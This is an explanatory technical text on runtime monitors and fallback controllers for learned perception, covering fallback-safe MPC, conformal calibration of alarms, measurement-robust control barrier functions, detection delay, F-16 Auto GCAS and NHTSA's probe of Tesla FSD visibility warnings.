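It starts braking gently at 53.3 m, requires 2.5 m/s² at 45 m if the car is still moving at 20 m/s, and requires the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m. A Simplex system would let the car continue to about 35.3 m and then brake fully.

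Both designs assume their input is the true state. If the camera reports 45 m when the obstacle is 35 m away, the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5.5 m/s², and the Simplex system does nothing.

### Fallback-safe model predictive control

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with this problem by assuming that some measurements never fail. The perception module's estimate x̂ of the full state may become arbitrarily wrong, but other sensors still supply an accurate partial measurement m(x). For example, a drone that loses its camera can still measure its tilt and velocity, but not its position.

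The method needs somewhere safe to go with only these measurements. A recovery set S is a set of safe states in which a recovery controller π can keep the system using m(x) alone. With w for a disturbance such as wind, this means

f(x, π(m(x)), w) ∈ S for every x in S and every possible w.

A drone that has landed in a field and switched off its motors is in a recovery set, because it can stay there without a camera. This requirement is stricter than the one for an invariant set, where the choice of command may depend on the full state.

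The drone also has to be able to get to the field. Sinha and colleagues ensure this with model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again. At every step, their controller makes a nominal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only m(x). The plans have to meet three conditions:

- The fallback plan keeps the system safe, within the limits on its commands, for every possible disturbance and every perception error x − x̂ in a chosen set E.
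- The fallback plan ends in the recovery set.
- Both plans begin with the same command.

The shared first command keeps the fallback available for one more step. Suppose the estimate is good at time t and the monitor raises an alarm at t + 1. The system has just carried out the first command of the fallback plan, so it can continue with the second without using the bad estimate from t + 1. If there is no alarm, the controller makes two new plans. A valid fallback plan still always exists, because the controller can take the rest of the old one and add a step of the recovery controller. A system that starts with a valid fallback therefore keeps one for as long as the errors stay in E.

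In the braking example, the camera measures the distance and wheel sensors measure the speed. The recovery set contains all states in which the car stands still in front of the obstacle, and the fallback is full braking. Suppose the camera is accurate to within 2 m in good conditions and reports 25 m. The true distance may be 23 m, and the car drives for another 0.1 s before the fallback can begin. Its speed v therefore has to satisfy

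0.1v + v²/12 ≤ 23,

which allows at most 16 m/s. The car has to slow down as it approaches, even while the camera works perfectly. If the sun then blinds the camera, the car can stop in time without another distance reading.

The designer chooses the error set E. Enlarging it makes the system more cautious in normal operation but triggers the fallback less often.

### Calibrating the monitor

The safety proof requires an alarm no later than the first time step at which the perception error leaves E. Sinha and colleagues take any score that tends to rise when perception gets worse, and use conformal prediction to set the threshold that triggers the fallback.

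They record runs in which the true state is available. From each run with a perception fault, they keep only the score at the first faulty step, because an alarm at that step or earlier is enough. Keeping one score per run also avoids the strong correlation between successive camera images, since the first faults of separate runs are independent.

Let n be the number of recorded faults and k the number of them with a higher score than the current image. Leaving ties aside, the monitor raises an alarm if

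(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

and the probability that it misses the first fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1).

With 49 recorded faults and δ = 0.08, the monitor raises an alarm if at most 45 of the recorded scores are higher than the current one. It misses a new fault only if that fault's score is among the lowest four of the 50 scores, counting its own. This happens 8% of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 10%.

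A useful monitor needs more recorded faults as the permitted risk falls, from at least ten for a 10% risk to about a million for a risk of one in a million. The risk applies to each run, so 10% is a very loose guarantee for an aircraft that taxis several times a day. If the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions adds to the risk.

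As with other conformal bounds, a poor score leads to more false alarms. If the calibration runs contained many faults like the side marking that misled TaxiNet, the threshold for an out-of-distribution score might have to be so low that ordinary images also raised alarms.

### A drone without a camera and an aircraft in the rain

Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone that moves in a vertical plane and loses its position estimate. They gave the drone a perfect monitor, so these simulations test only the value of keeping a fallback available.

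In the first scenario, the drone tried to land using its camera. Its recovery set contained states from which it could safely climb away. With the fallback constraint, it broke off the landing and climbed. It crashed under a controller that assumed perception would stay reliable, after its vision failed 1.5 seconds into the approach.

In the second scenario, the drone has to cross a road two metres wide and may land on either side but not on the road. With the constraint, it slowed down on the near side, kept a landing there available, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. For comparison, a simulated controller looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, using the last good position estimate. This drone came down on the road. The alarm was immediate, but the drone was already too far over the road to reach safe ground.

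The full system, including the calibrated monitor, controlled a taxiing aircraft in the X-Plane simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in runs where the weather could worsen partway through. E allowed errors of up to 1.3 m in offset and 7 degrees in heading. The monitor's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

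The experiment used 100 runs for calibration and 900 new ones for testing. The share of missed faults stayed within the guarantee at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the guarantee allowed only 5% missed faults. At the 10% setting, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

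Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary. In most of these, a perception error probably did leave E, so the alarm was not false by the paper's definition, but the error would have been harmless. Sinha and colleagues name this as a weakness and suggest tuning the monitor to failures of the whole system, as Gupta and colleagues do with their tube labels.

The weather also made the test fairly easy for the autoencoder, because rain or snow changes the whole image. A subtle fault would be harder to detect without many false alarms.

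### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

If engineers can bound the estimation error at all times, they can do without an alarm. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this error to the barrier condition. They consider systems in which the command u enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u. With D = ∇φ · f₀ and G = ∇φ · f₁, the ordinary condition is D(x) + G(x)u ≥ −α(φ(x)). The robust version uses the estimate x̂:

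D(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_D + L_α + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(φ(x̂)).

- D(x̂) is the rate at which φ would change without a command, and G(x̂)u is the effect of the command.
- ε is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state, given the current reading.
- L_D, L_α and L_G limit how fast D, α(φ) and G can change from one state to the next. Multiplied by ε, they limit how much each quantity can differ between the estimate and the true state.
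- ‖u‖ is the size of the command. It multiplies L_G because an uncertain effect matters more when the command is strong.

If the inequality holds, the ordinary barrier condition holds at every state within ε of the estimate, so the command is safe for all of them. Miao and colleagues' rule of acting on the riskiest possible state does not ensure this when the possible states lie on both sides of a lane.

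Suppose the car's speed is known and only the distance is uncertain. D and G do not depend on the distance, so L_D and L_G are zero, L_α is 1 per second, and the condition becomes

u ≥ 6 − 0.3(φ̂ − ε),

where φ̂ is the value of φ at the reported distance. With readings between 0.9 and 1.3 times the true distance, a reading of 45 m can be off by up to 10.4 m. The filter then requires 5.6 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² for a perfect reading. At a reading of 43 m, it requires 6.1 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so no admissible command is left. The car also pays for the error bound in clear weather, because nothing tells the filter that the reading is good.

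Even unlimited commands may not be enough. Take a point where D = −1, G = 0.5, α(φ) = 0.8, L_D + L_α = 2 and L_G = 1. The condition is then

0.5u − ε(2 + |u|) ≥ 0.2.

A command of 1 is enough for ε = 0.1, but ε = 0.4 requires a command of 10. For ε = 0.5, strengthening the command adds as much uncertainty as benefit, so no command meets the condition. In general, no command meets it when ε is at least as large as both |G|/L_G and (D + α(φ))/(L_D + L_α).

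Dean and colleagues turn this limit into an accuracy requirement for perception. The requirement varies from state to state, so they recommend collecting more training images where the controller tolerates less error. When no command meets the condition, practical versions of the filter relax it and penalise the amount of relaxation, so the software always returns a command, but that command may not be safe.

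Two tests of the robust filter used a simulated Segway that has to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. In the first, the measured tilt was shifted by a constant 0.2, presumably in radians (about 11 degrees). In the second, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and tilt from a camera at 15 frames per second. In both, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter and stayed inside with the robust one.

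The paper plots only one run per filter in each test, which is weak evidence. The theorem does not strictly cover the camera run with the robust filter, because the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed 0.2, and the researchers estimated the L values from a grid of states. The theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same camera image, so it does not cover changing weather unless the designer sets ε for the worst conditions.

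Fallback-safe MPC avoids that choice because its error bound only has to hold until the alarm, but it depends on the alarm coming in time.

### What a late alarm costs

A car travelling at 20 m/s loses 2 m of braking distance for every 0.1 s of detection delay. If it must start braking 33.3 m from an obstacle to stop in time but starts late, it hits the obstacle at the following speeds.

| Delay | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
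|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 15.5 m/s |

The first tenth of a second of delay is the most harmful, because the car uses up most of its stopping distance while it is still moving fast. A designer who knows that detection takes up to 0.5 s can compensate by raising the threshold from 35.3 m to 45.3 m.

In fallback-safe MPC, a late alarm invalidates the fallback. At the first undetected fault, the controller makes both plans from a wrong estimate and carries out their shared first command. When the alarm sounds, the stored fallback plan starts from a state the system may never have been in. To allow for a delay, the designer would have to require a fallback that still works after any commands the controller might issue in the meantime, which for the car could include accelerating.

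Monitors commonly reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged images in a row, but this delays the alarm. Suppose a monitor checks ten images per second and falsely flags 1% of them, or about one every ten seconds. If the errors were independent, requiring three flagged images in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 28 hours. But the alarm would come at least 0.2 s and 4 m later. If the monitor flags 90% of images during a real failure, the chance that it flags all of the first three is also only 73%.

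### False alarms, switching back and dangerous fallbacks

A false alarm can itself cause an accident. Suppose the car brakes fully for an obstacle that is not there while another car is following 20 m behind at the same speed. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard, the two cars collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² would avoid this collision, but the first car would then need 66.7 m to stop for a real obstacle. A gentler fallback therefore needs an earlier alarm, which is usually less reliable.

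Standing still may also be unsafe. If the state includes the surrounding traffic, a stationary car in a motorway lane is not in a recovery set, because another vehicle may hit it. The hard shoulder would be better, but finding it normally requires the camera that has just failed. The car could steer there by following a fallback plan made before the failure, using wheel speed and a gyroscope to track its position, if the shoulder is close enough for the position error to stay small.

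Designers also have to decide when the primary controller regains control. In an unlatched system, it regains control as soon as the danger has passed. Near a threshold, control may then switch back and forth rapidly, which can wear out actuators. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. A car driving through alternating sun and shade, for example, might brake and accelerate repeatedly. Setting a lower threshold for ending an alarm than for starting one reduces chatter. A latched system keeps the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met. Fallback-safe MPC never returns to normal operation within a run, so a single false alarm leaves the aircraft stopped on the runway.

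Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system that prevents F-16s from flying into the ground. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Collision avoidance came last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make them do so. In an earlier study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the system's engineers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

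In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS uses navigation data and a terrain map, so its success does not show that a monitor of learned perception can be as reliable. Under its "do no harm" principle, it also does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. A car cannot follow the same rule when its camera fails unless someone is ready to take over the driving.

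### Handing control to a driver

Many automated cars rely on a person as the fallback. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well this works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver.

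NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the preliminary stage of the investigation, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, warned the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses included further crashes that followed a similar pattern. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

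Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also warns that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In these documents, the agency has not yet established a defect.

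A warning immediately before a crash gives even an attentive driver little chance to avoid it. At 20 m/s, a car one second from a stationary obstacle is 20 m away. If the driver brakes fully the moment the alert appears, the car still hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. A driver who first has to look up and understand the situation may not brake before the impact.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the timing of each stage of the handover. It asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after the obscurity first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver and to decide whether FSD should disengage, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. Each interval uses up distance, as the detection delay does in the braking example, and the driver's reaction time uses up more.

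The letter also says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that visibility was too poor for FSD or that they had to intervene. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards.
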